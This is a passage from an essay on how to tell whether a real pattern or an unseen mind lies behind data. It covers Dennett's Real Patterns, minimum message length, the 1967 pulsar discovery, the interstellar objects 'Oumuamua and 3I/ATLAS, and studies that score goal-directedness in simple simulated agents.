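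Some groups of cells move across the grid or destroy others, and in principle one could build a general-purpose computer from them. By one estimate, a version that also reproduced itself would need about ten trillion cells. The computer could run a chess program. To predict White's next move, an observer who knew only the rule for cells would have to follow trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who understood which cells represented which pieces could look for a good move instead. Her forecast might fail because the program played badly or because stray cells damaged the machine, but she would have far less work to do, even though the physics of this world is simple and completely known.

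### Patterns in 900 dots

*Real Patterns* gives an exact meaning to the claim that the Martian would be missing something real. Dennett starts with six pictures, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, forming five black bars. A program then adds a different amount of random noise to each frame, leaving the bars almost perfect in one and completely erased in another.

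A *bit map* can transmit any frame by stating the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. For a frame with few errors, describing the bars and listing the wrong dots is shorter. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about 90. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

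With a quarter of the dots wrong, listing 225 exceptions at ten bits each would take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. But we can instead number all the possible sets of 225 dots and send only the number of the right set, which takes about 730 bits. The bars are therefore still a real pattern by Dennett's definition. Once half the dots are wrong at random, no code based on the bars saves any bits on average.

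Dennett argues that calling the frames A to F and sending a single letter would be cheating, because a general system needs a name for every possible arrangement of 900 dots, and its longest names would take as many bits as the bit map. An observer can also miss a pattern that is really there. If someone converts the dots into a string of numbers and letters, the bars become almost impossible to see, although the string contains the same information.

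Noise doesn't have to count against a pattern if the observer allows for it. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern that is right 70% of the time, and Brown uses a complicated one that is right 95% of the time because it also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. If each bets a dollar at even odds, Jones gains 40 cents a bet on average and Brown gains 90. But if Jones can make three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones earns more. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation each pattern takes.

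### Two accounts of Ella

Jones and Brown then try to predict a woman called Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their accounts mostly agree. Suppose they each make 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 90 of them and are right about 85 of those. They disagree about the other ten, and each is right about five. Each is therefore right 90 times in total. If neither can find a pattern in his errors, the results give no reason to prefer one account over the other.

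Brown and Jones may disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. If Brown predicts that she will, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does, Dennett doesn't think this necessarily proves that Brown understood her better. Jones may treat his wrong prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Evidence from the final seconds would favour Brown, but both men chose to ignore such fine details when they adopted the intentional stance.

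The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which measure the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails, because switching scales never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze. On his view, both accounts of Ella can describe real patterns, and there may be no further fact about which beliefs are truly hers. He still thinks observers can reject some accounts. If someone says Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then needs another strange story to explain why she thought so, they have probably got her wrong.

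Dennett thought such ties would be very rare in practice. In *True Believers* he cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. His case for indeterminacy therefore rests on the possibility of a tie over a person, rather than on two actual observers with equally good records.

### What successful prediction proves

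Philosophers who agree that attributing beliefs and desires predicts behaviour well still disagree about why. According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if the pattern in someone's behaviour matched a clearer pattern in the brain, written in an internal "language of thought". The printed frames also came from a clearer pattern, because the program produced perfect bars and then added the noise.

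Dennett replies with another set of frames, produced in nearly the opposite way. Black dots start out loosely clustered around five positions in each row. A program then repeatedly picks three dots, one above another, and gives all three the colour of the majority. Sharp-edged bars gradually appear, although the process did not start with perfect bars. A close look can distinguish the two kinds of frame, because the second more often has edges slightly out of place, but an observer may reasonably use the same short description for both.

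Language could sharpen beliefs and desires in a similar way. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many he would like. Any number would make his desire sound more exact than it had been. Dennett still took Fodor's language of thought hypothesis seriously, because the finite brain can learn new theories and vocabularies almost without limit, and human language was the only known system of representation that worked like this. In 1981 he expected some loose version of the hypothesis to prove correct, but he denied that successful prediction was enough to establish it.

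Paul Churchland admired how well people predict one another by attributing beliefs, but he expected neuroscience to find a far better pattern and replace beliefs altogether. Dennett agrees that a complete description of the brain would explain some of what now looks like noise, but he doubts that anyone could use it, because it might be hardly shorter than the bit map. His own position, which he calls mild realism, is that beliefs are real in roughly the way that centres of gravity are. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, but physicists use it because it helps them describe real forces. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

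Usefulness may be too weak a guide to what exists. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) starts from the fact that any set of data equals any pattern plus a remainder. A week of daily temperatures, for example, equals the first seven digits of pi plus a correction for each day. Scientists regularly find several patterns in the same data. Oceanographers attribute the largest variations in sea level to the Earth's rotation and smaller ones to gravity, tides and winds. Someone studying one of these causes treats as noise the variations that someone studying another uses as evidence.

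McAllister argues that looking for a short description is not a reliable way to pick out the patterns with real causes, because how much a pattern shortens the description depends on whatever else affects the data. Suppose the caretaker's visitor still puts the jars in order every night, but a cleaner rearranges them before morning on nine nights in ten. The shortest account of what the caretaker sees might describe only the cleaner, even though the visitor still exists and wants the same thing.

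He also rejects successful prediction as the criterion for whether a pattern is real. A pattern that fits new data badly is still present in that data, but with more noise, and he thinks any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. Since something in the world must have caused every part of the data, he concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

At least for a bettor, one limit on which patterns count is not arbitrary, because a pattern that predicts new data no better than chance earns nothing. The digits of pi, for example, will not help anyone forecast tomorrow's temperature. McAllister's argument therefore doesn't undermine the caretaker's reasons for using her forecast. It does more to weaken Dennett's inference from a successful forecast to the reality of what it describes, because a visitor can exist without improving the shortest description of the data.

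The length of a description also depends on the language used. A language with a single word for Dennett's bars can mention them very briefly. Someone who had already seen a frame of pure noise could invent a language with a one-letter name for that frame and then declare it a real pattern. An observer can prevent this by choosing the language before she looks at the data. The choice also matters less between general-purpose programming languages. A program in one can translate descriptions written in the other, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. A 500-bit difference hardly matters to someone describing years of Ella's behaviour. But the caretaker saved only 35 bits over ten mornings, so her choice of language could decide whether she should believe in her visitor.

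## An alien machine and a pulsing star: the cost of supposing an unknown mind

Supposing that she had a visitor added 20 bits to the caretaker's explanation but shortened her description of the jars by 35. *Minimum message length* is a statistical method that compares explanations by the total number of bits needed to state each one and then the data. Wallace and Boulton (1968) developed it in *An information measure for classification* to decide when it is worth sorting a collection of things into classes, not to study minds.

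### A message in two parts

A zoologist who has measured several hundred fur seals could send the figures to a colleague one by one. Or he could first describe a few species, with the average measurements of each and how much they vary, and then give each seal's species and its differences from the average. Describing the species lengthens the message, but if the seals within each species are much alike, the differences are small and take few bits to write down. Wallace and Boulton propose that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest complete message. Their program Snob classifies things this way, and its first results agreed well with conventional taxonomy.

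Message length can settle the number of species, because each new species improves the fit but adds a description to the message. Choosing by fit alone would mean adding species until every seal had its own. The same reasoning shows how much precision an average needs. For n seals whose measurements have a standard deviation of σ (a measure of their spread), Wallace and Boulton calculate that the sender should round the average to steps of σ√(12/n). The steps are one standard deviation for 12 seals and a tenth of one for 1,200.

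Wallace (1993), in *How to do Inductive Inference using Information Theory*, extends the idea to explanations in general. A sender and a receiver share the same background knowledge, but only the sender has the data. His message first states a hypothesis and then gives the data in a code that would be efficient if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the data are the masses of some small objects, the forces acting on them and their accelerations. If the sender begins with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, he can replace the forces with small corrections for measurement error. Wallace accepts an explanation only if the whole message is shorter than the data would be on their own, and he prefers the shortest.

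The method is closely related to Bayes's theorem. The most efficient code uses −log₂ P bits for an event with probability P, so the length of the message is

length = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis and P(D | H) is the likelihood. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the hypothesis with the shortest message has the largest product of prior and likelihood. Bayes's theorem divides that product by the overall probability of the data, which is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the shortest message is also the most probable. A message that is 10 bits shorter means odds of 1,024 to one in favor of its hypothesis. The caretaker's 20 bits for a visitor were the first part of such a message, and her 11 bits for the ten mornings of the test were the second.

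### Why a goal can't just repeat the data

Specifying that a mind wanted one particular string of thirty coin flips takes 30 bits, the same as recording the flips. The message must also encode the existence of the mind, and if that takes 25 bits, the total is at least 55. Supposing a mind would not shorten the message for a longer string either, because each extra flip would also add a bit to the description of the goal.

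*Occam's Razor*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, gives a smaller example. If a coin shows HTTHHT, the hypothesis that someone fixed it to show that sequence fits 64 times better than the hypothesis that it is fair. Stating the sequence takes six bits, and the penalty for that added length exactly cancels the advantage. If the penalty were any smaller, we would eventually conclude that every fair coin was fixed.

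Leaving the goal out doesn't help either. The essay discusses the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Someone who uses this to explain the sequence 0101010101 still has to send the sequence, so the accusation only makes the message longer. A commenter objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a regular sequence than a jumbled one. The reply was that the message would then contain the accusation, a rule for the regular sequence and the remaining data, and would be shorter without the accusation.

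Supposing a goal can shorten the description of the results if the goal is simple, such as "all heads", or if it keeps recurring. If the same thirty results came up again, one statement of the goal would cover both runs, and describing them would take about 55 bits instead of 60. Even then, "the machine that flips the coin repeats itself" would probably take fewer bits than supposing a mind.

No hypothesis can shorten every string. A code chosen before anyone sees the flips can save 10 bits or more on at most one string in 1,024, and it must make others longer. Wallace concludes that any hypothesis that passes his test could be refuted, because for some conceivable data it would add more bits than it saved.

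### A ball on a storeroom floor

A full example needs a cost for each part of the message. The costs below are assumed, and nobody has measured the cost of a mind.

Suppose the caretaker leaves a wooden ball in another locked storeroom every evening, each time on a different one of the floor's 1,024 tiles. On each of the next twenty mornings, she finds the ball on one of the eight tiles nearest a certain spot by the door. If the ball moves by chance alone, every tile is equally likely, so recording its position takes 10 bits each morning, or 200 bits for all twenty.

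To suppose a mind instead, she first needs 25 bits for its existence, which corresponds to a prior of about one in 34 million. Naming its favourite tile takes 10 bits. She also has to specify how close to that tile it gets the ball, and she allows for ten levels of power, at which the ball ends up on the favourite tile, among the nearest two, among the nearest four, and so on up to the nearest 512. Choosing a level takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Each morning's tile then takes only 3 bits, enough to pick one out of eight.

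| Bits needed to state | Chance | A mind | A sloping floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| The favourite or lowest tile | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| How close the ball gets | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Twenty mornings | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 98.3 | 88.3 |

The hypothesis of a mind starts 38.3 bits behind chance and gains 7 bits each morning. After five mornings it is still behind, with a total of 53.3 bits against 50 for chance. After six it is ahead, at 56.3 against 60. Over all twenty mornings, the epistemic profit is about 102 bits. The case against chance therefore hardly depends on the guess of 25 bits for a mind, which would have to be about 127 bits for chance to draw level.

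The caretaker could state the goal less exactly, naming a block of four tiles in 8 bits instead of a single tile in 10. But she might then have to allow for sixteen tiles each morning instead of eight, which takes an extra bit every time. If so, naming the exact tile takes fewer bits in total from the third morning on.

A floor that slopes down to the spot by the door would give the same forecasts. The caretaker stipulates only 15 bits for it, because sloping floors are more common than invisible visitors. The slope's message is 10 bits shorter than the mind's, which makes the slope about a thousand times more probable. More mornings of the same kind won't change this, because each takes 3 bits to describe under either hypothesis.

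So she lays a plank across the floor between the ball and the door, leaving a gap at one end. If the floor slopes, the ball should come to rest on one of eight tiles along the plank. If a mind wants the ball by the door, it should take the ball through the gap. She writes down both forecasts before she locks up, because *Measuring Optimization Power* rates predicting evidence above explaining it afterwards. In each forecast, she gives the eight predicted tiles a combined probability of 99% and divides the last 1% among the other 1,016 to allow for surprises.

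In the morning the ball is by the door again. This takes about 3 bits to describe if there is a mind and 16.6 if there is only a slope, so the explanation with a mind, which was 10 bits longer, is now 3.6 bits shorter. That difference is too small to settle the matter, because the caretaker's estimate of how many bits it takes to describe a mind could easily be off by 4. If the same thing happens on two more mornings, the difference will be about 31 bits.

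### A machine with no known purpose

The caretaker could work out what her visitor wanted because she saw where the ball kept ending up. In a post of 7 November 2008, Yudkowsky asks whether an observer could recognise an intelligence without any idea of what it ultimately wants. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming chrome machine. Its flexible cables carry large currents without resistance at high temperatures, and dozens of gears turn in perfect mesh. He has no hypothesis about the machine's purpose, yet he recognises it as the work of an alien intelligence.

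This seems to contradict his own measure of optimization power, which requires a preference ordering to compute a score. He answers that the machine's parts solve problems that arise under many different goals. It is often more efficient to generate force in one place and use gears to transmit it to another. Most randomly shaped gears would jam or fly apart, so an observer can judge how well these gears transmit force without knowing what the force is for. Metal also keeps its shape for a long time, which helps any maker who wants the machine to keep doing the same job.

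Some invented numbers illustrate how much evidence this could provide. Suppose the observer considers ten kinds of goal equally likely, and eight of them require a machine that moves force around. If a maker with one of those eight goals has a 1% chance of using meshed gears, a maker of unknown purpose has a 0.8% chance. If lifeless processes have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such gears, finding them favours a maker by a factor of eight million, or about 23 bits. That is nearly the 25 bits the caretaker needed to justify supposing a mind, and the superconducting cable could provide the rest.

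The calculation works only because the observer started with a short list of sensible goals. Yudkowsky stresses that she must expect an alien's goals to have some order. If she thought the alien equally likely to want any arrangement of matter, she would have no more reason to expect gears from it than dust or a rainstorm. She could just as well suppose that elves had arranged the dust in her room. An alien whose goals changed at random from moment to moment could not achieve them, and even if it did, nobody could tell.

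Message length gives a reason to favour orderly goals. If travellers saw aliens baking cheesecakes in many places and at many times, "the aliens like cheesecake" would take far fewer bits to state than a separate wish for each place and time.

An observer who has identified only these intermediate goals can expect the gears she hasn't examined to mesh too, and can expect that jamming one will stop whatever it drives, but she can't say what the machine will produce. A commenter on the post doubted that she could even call the gears well made. A bomb works by flying apart, so anyone who praises a machine for holding together has already guessed something about its function.

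### The watchmaker and natural selection

Another commenter warned that Yudkowsky was very close to restating the watchmaker argument. In 1802, the clergyman William Paley argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker from how its parts worked together, and that the parts of plants and animals pointed to God in the same way. Charles Darwin published another explanation, natural selection, in 1859. Living things vary, inherit many of their parents' variations and leave different numbers of offspring, so useful variations accumulate over generations without anyone planning them.

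Natural selection can even make gears. Young planthoppers of the genus *Issus* have rows of interlocking teeth at the base of their hind legs, which make both legs kick at the same moment when the insect jumps. This changes the calculation for the alien machine, because the factor of eight million compared a maker with lifeless processes. If natural selection had one chance in a thousand of producing such gears, the gears would favour a maker over selection by a factor of only eight, or 3 bits.

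One commenter argued by elimination. He could see no way for a metal machine full of clockwork and cable to arise naturally, so he concluded that somebody must have designed it. This argument's strength depends on how many natural processes the observer knows about. Another participant compared a heap of mud with a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. A few sentences would describe the crystal, while a description of every grain in the mud would be enormously long. But mud forms by common natural processes and salt normally grows in cubes, so only the crystal suggests a maker, even though it is simpler.

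According to one reply to the watchmaker objection, Paley was right about how highly optimized living things are and wrong only in concluding that God was responsible. The reply's second point is that alien engineers are a very different hypothesis from God, because we already know that the universe can produce intelligent beings. This is a good reason to give engineers a smaller complexity penalty than God, but no reason to prefer them to natural selection.

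To tell whether selection or a builder made the machine, the observer needs evidence that one would probably produce more often than the other. Selection works on things that reproduce, so if it shaped the machine directly, she should expect to find others of its kind, some of them simpler, with parts that help them reproduce. If she finds a single machine that can't copy itself, next to a workshop full of spare gears, a builder is more likely. The builder still might not plan anything, since spiders build webs without an engineer's understanding of them. If she only wants to predict what the gears will do next, she doesn't need to know whether the machine evolved or was built, because Dennett's design stance covers both.

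### The first pulsar

Radio astronomers in Cambridge faced a real version of this problem in 1967. In July they began using a new telescope that Antony Hewish had designed to find quasars, which are very distant and bright radio sources, by the way they flicker. His graduate student Jocelyn Bell read the charts by hand, covering 96 feet of paper a day (Bell Burnell, 1979, *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*). In August she noticed some "scruff" that looked neither like a flickering source nor quite like man-made interference, and she found that it came from the same patch of sky each time. At the end of November, a faster recorder showed a series of pulses about 1⅓ seconds apart.

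By then the group had nicknamed the source LGM, for "little green men". Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, uses letters and later recollections to trace how seriously they meant it. The nickname began as a joke. Paul Scott, who co-wrote the discovery paper, later said it was really an umbrella term for any source that wasn't natural, and used that way it explained as little as the witch did.

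The evidence then began to look more like a signal. The pulses were extremely regular. John Pilkington found that they occupied a narrow band of frequencies that swept downward, much like some military radar. He also found that the source had to be less than about 5,000 kilometres across, far smaller than an ordinary star. The geophysicist Edward Bullard told Hewish over lunch that narrow-band pulses would probably mean intelligence.

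The group had to rule out human senders first. The source returned in step with the stars, about four minutes earlier each day, which ordinary interference doesn't do. But other astronomers also keep time by the stars, so the group asked nearby observatories whether they were transmitting. According to Bell Burnell, they also ruled out radar echoes from the moon, satellites in peculiar orbits and a large corrugated metal building just south of the telescope. Two colleagues picked up the pulses with a different telescope, which showed that the equipment was not at fault. Pilkington's measurements showed that the source was outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.

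The astronomers still could not test for a sender with unknown aims, so Hewish assumed that intelligent beings would live on a planet orbiting a star. The pulses would then arrive slightly closer together as the planet moved toward the Earth and slightly further apart as it moved away. A planet moving as fast as the Earth, at 30 kilometres a second, could change the spacing by one part in 10,000. Hewish timed the pulses from 11 December until early January and found only the change that the Earth's own motion would produce.

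This result did not refute the sender hypothesis. The planet's orbit might have been face-on to the Earth, which would produce no such change, or the transmitter might have been drifting far from any star. Suppose the chance of finding no change was one in ten under the sender hypothesis, but almost certain for a natural source without a companion. The result would then have been about 3.3 bits of evidence against the sender hypothesis.

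On 21 December, Bell walked in on Hewish and Martin Ryle, the head of the group, as they discussed what to do if the signals proved artificial. That evening she noticed more scruff in a different part of the sky, and a few hours later her recording showed pulses 1.2 seconds apart. She thought it very unlikely that two lots of little green men would choose the same improbable frequency and the same time to signal the same planet. In January she confirmed two more sources.

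Hewish told Time magazine that so many sources suggested a natural phenomenon. A single civilisation with four transmitters would remove the coincidence, but anyone who proposed it would have to justify that extra claim and explain why the transmitters ran at different rates. Natural objects of a given type are usually numerous, so an astronomer who has found one can expect to find others.

Meanwhile, Peter Scheuer had shown that the gas between the stars could explain the signal's odd features. The gas delays lower frequencies more than higher ones, so an ordinary burst across many frequencies arrives as a downward sweep. It can also make a source fade for long periods. By Penny's timeline, the group dropped the idea of a sender in the first week of January, before Hewish thought of neutron stars in the middle of the month. Neutron stars are the collapsed cores of dead stars, about ten kilometres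 across.

So the group gave up the idea of a sender before they had a particular natural object to explain the pulses. The message-length test supports that decision. "A pulse every 1⅓ seconds from this point in the sky" already shortened the record enormously, and adding a sender would only have made the description longer. The neutron star explanation, by contrast, led to new predictions. A spinning neutron star should slow down as it loses energy, and astronomers later found that pulsars do slow down.

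The pulses fitted friendly senders and dangerous ones equally well, as Ryle's remarks show. He later wrote that the group first thought other beings were trying to make contact. But before Christmas he had told Hewish, half joking, that they should burn the records, because people would want to reply and the aliens might then invade.

### Two interstellar objects

Claims about alien technology in the solar system have faced the same difficulty. In October 2017, astronomers using a telescope in Hawaii discovered 'Oumuamua, the first object from outside the solar system seen passing through it. Its brightness varied about tenfold as it tumbled, which suggested an unusually long or flat shape. As it left, it slowed slightly less than expected from the Sun's gravity alone. Escaping gas often has this effect on comets, but astronomers saw no gas or dust around 'Oumuamua.

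In 2018 the astrophysicists Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb calculated that the pressure of sunlight could explain the push if the object was less than a millimetre thick. They suggested that it might be a light sail, a thin sheet that someone had built for light to push. Other researchers looked for natural explanations. Alan Jackson and Steven Desch proposed in 2021 that it was a fragment of frozen nitrogen from a planet like Pluto. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that radiation had produced hydrogen inside water ice, and that the hydrogen escaped as the Sun warmed the ice.

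These natural explanations also rest on special assumptions, and 'Oumuamua is now too far away for anyone to check them. But they combine familiar things, while the sail also requires a builder. Bialy and Loeb's proposal did allow a definite prediction, because the effect of sunlight on a thin sheet can be calculated. That prediction follows from the sheet's physical properties, though, and would be the same whatever the builder wanted. If the builder wanted a working sail, the tumbling is hard to explain, unless one also assumes that the sail was derelict.

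Astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object, in July 2025. Loeb and two colleagues soon asked whether it might be alien technology, although they wrote that it was by far most likely a natural object, probably a comet. They pointed out that its path lay within five degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit and passed fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, which might suit a probe. A randomly oriented path would lie that close to the plane about once in 260 cases, so the alignment provides at most 8 bits of evidence for a probe. It is weaker evidence for someone who noticed it only after searching many of the object's features for anything unusual. Telescopes showed a cloud of gas and dust around 3I/ATLAS, and in November 2025 NASA said it was a comet.

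Someone could still argue that its makers had disguised a probe as a comet. The absence of visible gas would then support an artificial origin for one object, while its presence would not count against an artificial origin for the other. A hypothesis that fits either result must divide its probability between them. Suppose that a natural origin gives a 90% chance of visible gas, while a mind with unspecified aims gives 50%. Seeing gas then counts against the mind hypothesis by about 0.85 bits, in addition to the bits needed to suppose a mind at all. Specifying the disguise in advance could raise the 50% to 90%, but this would only match the prediction from a natural origin, and specifying the disguise would require more bits.

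### What nobody can calculate

All these comparisons use the shortest descriptions people have found. The ideal standard would be the shortest computer program that produces the data, but no general procedure can find it. An observer would have to run every shorter program to see whether it produced the same data. Some of them would run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from slow ones.

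*Solomonoff induction* combines the predictions of all possible programs, giving more weight to programs that are short and fit the data well. *Occam's Razor* notes that this method is uncomputable if every program is allowed. Li and Vitanyi (1997) describe choosing the shortest two-part message as a computable approximation to an ideal of this kind. According to *Minimum Message Length (MML)*, even the strict form of minimum message length is too laborious for all but simple problems, so statisticians approximate it too.

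By writing out the message, the caretaker can therefore show that she needs fewer bits to describe the ball if she supposes a mind than if she supposes chance, but she can't rule out an even shorter description without a mind. The Cambridge astronomers were in the same position in December 1967, when none of them had yet thought of neutron stars.

The length of the message needed to describe a mind also depends on the language used. *Occam's Razor* observes that the Norse could explain lightning by an angry god, Thor, much more easily than anyone can explain Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, because people already understand anger but have to learn calculus. Yet a computer program that simulates the equations is far shorter than one that simulates an emotional mind. People readily suppose hidden agents, so they may not notice how much the word "mind" leaves unstated.

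A later commenter thought this argument overstated how complex Thor is. Anyone describing the world already has to describe at least one human mind, their own, and can add a second with few extra bits by referring back to the first. On this view, Thor takes many bits to describe because of his supernatural powers.

Wallace's account of prior probabilities supports part of this reply. He treats the receiver of the message as a general-purpose computer. The computer's design determines how many bits it takes to make it behave as if a given hypothesis were true. If explanations often require multiplication, he argues, it makes sense to build a computer that can already multiply. Similarly, an observer who constantly explains her neighbours' behaviour by what they want could use a computer that already has a model of wanting.

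A model of a human mind written in a bare programming language might take millions of bits, far more than it could save in describing twenty mornings with a ball. The caretaker's figure of 25 bits is reasonable only because she lives among people, some of whom break into storerooms. Someone examining an alien machine can reuse less of what she knows. She knows something from experience about planning and having goals, but not what an alien would want or be able to do, and nobody knows how many bits she should add to account for that.

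## Agents in small simulated worlds: computing whether a goal predicts

The caretaker had to guess how many bits a mind would add to her message, but in a small simulated world, an experimenter can list every hypothesis she is willing to consider and have a computer calculate how well each one predicts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) did this in *Agents and Devices* with a triangle that moves around a grid. They turned Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two families of predictors and compared them using Bayes's theorem.

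### Devices and agents

The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and the grid contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenters steer the triangle along a path. A program then calculates how probable that path would be if the triangle were a *device*, which only reacts to what is in front of it, and if it were an *agent* trying to reach a balloon.

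A device's move depends on its last move and on the cell it is facing. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, ways to assign a move to each. The program estimates the probability of each move from what the triangle did earlier in the same situation, rather than trying every assignment. The first time a situation comes up, each move gets a probability of one in four. If the situation has come up three times and the triangle turned left every time, another left turn gets a probability of four in seven.

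For the agents, the program first works out the quickest routes to each balloon. It assumes that the triangle makes mistakes at some constant rate and otherwise follows a quickest route. The program treats every rate as equally likely at first, so after ten steps in a row along a quickest route, it assigns a probability of 11/12 to the next step being along one too. The balloon the triangle is heading for is its preference and the rate of mistakes shows its power, so the program estimates both at once.

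The program averages over all the devices and all the agents, starting with even odds between the two families. This averaging penalizes complexity. The four balloons share the agents' probability, so singling one out takes 2 bits, and the device family predicts poorly whenever the triangle enters a situation for the first time. But because the odds start even, the program has no equivalent of the caretaker's 25-bit penalty for assuming that a mind exists.

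### Which paths look purposeful

The table shows how many bits each family needs to describe five of the paths, converted from the natural logarithms that Orseau and colleagues report. Guessing every move at random would take 2 bits a step.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
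| A slow route to the blue balloon | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| A change of course to the green balloon | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 | Probably a device |

Supposing a goal makes the circling harder to predict. The agent family needs 54 bits for it, while guessing would take only 50. On the direct route to the magenta balloon, the agent family saves about 10 bits, which makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the program still puts the odds of an agent over a device at almost 100,000 to one. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is so hard to reach that getting there at all outweighs the detours as evidence.

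The change of course counts as an agent's behaviour only because the program lets an agent change its goal. With a single fixed goal, the agent family would need 133 bits, and the device family would need far fewer. The program gives a change of goal a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so a change at step 20 adds about 6.4 bits, including 2 for naming the new balloon. A correct prediction can save at most 2 bits a step, so the new goal has to predict more than three further steps well to make up for the added bits. An observer who follows this rule therefore can't explain every turn as a change of goal.

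The program gives the device a probability of 92% on the random path, even though both families predicted that path worse than guessing would. Bayes's theorem compares the two families only with each other. The caretaker also compared her visitor with chance, and by that test it isn't worth supposing either a device or an agent here.

In another test, the triangle went straight until it met a wall and then turned right. The program classified it as a device. The program could only test goals involving the four balloons, so it couldn't test whether the triangle wanted to avoid walls, which Orseau and colleagues remark someone might be tempted to say. The classification means that a simple habit predicts the path better than a desire for a balloon does.

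### Devices that plan

Devices on the grid remember one move and see one cell, so they can't plan. Real mechanisms can be far more complicated. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, much longer than the description "it wants to win at Go."

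In principle, the device family could include every possible program, with more weight on shorter ones, as in Solomonoff induction. But one of these programs takes the description of any goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. Any agent is then also a device, and describing it as a device adds at most the length of this planning program to the description. That length is fixed, so a longer path gives the agent family no further advantage.

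Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. This penalty would count planning time against devices but not against agents, so almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the agents' penalty for each bit of the goal's description. They tested neither idea on the grid, where the devices' limited memory and vision were already enough to distinguish them from agents. The line between agents and devices therefore depends on how much computation the observer allows a device. She has a practical reason to limit it if she has to do the same computation to make her prediction.

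### Scoring a single goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) calculate how much better a goal predicts behaviour than guessing does, without comparing it to a rival device. The result is a score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), rather than a verdict like the one Orseau's program gives.

The simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The observer first supposes a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. She then works out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, she takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, as measured by *entropy*, so that she assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its success.

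The most random behaviour follows the exponential rule, where λ represents power. The mouse's odds are four to one and its two outcomes differ by 2 in utility, so a λ of about 0.69 best predicts its choices. The observer then needs about 0.72 bits on average to describe each choice. With random guessing, the observer would need 1 bit, so the mouse's score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit.

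If a system has four possible moves and an observer treats them as equally likely, each move carries 2 bits of uncertainty, so no system can score more than 2 bits per step. A system reaches this maximum if it always makes the single move that best serves its goal. The maximum total score is higher for a longer task because the observer has more chances to see evidence of a goal.

Unlike Wentworth's conversion of utilities into bits, the score stays the same if every utility doubles, because the best λ halves. A system also scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, so the mouse scores zero for wanting rain, even if it rains every time it finds the cheese.

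A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit for the goal of getting it, with a negative λ. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether a system's performance is likely to be an accident, and failing every time is as unlikely to happen by accident as succeeding every time. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score for anyone who wants to distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

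### Searching for an unknown goal

An observer who doesn't know the goal can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. If the mouse cares only about whether it gets the cheese, there are only three to try, since it can want the cheese, want to avoid it or be indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a small neural network and adjust the network and λ together, each time in the direction that improves the predictions. The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so the score it returns may be too low.

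MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Three times in ten, wind blows it one square further up than it intended. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and they scored the best behaviour each time. The scores below are in bits.

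| Squares in the goal | Score for the real goal | Score for the goal found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 49 |
| 2 | 31 | 46 |
| 3 | 24 | 48 |
| 4 | 27 | 51 |

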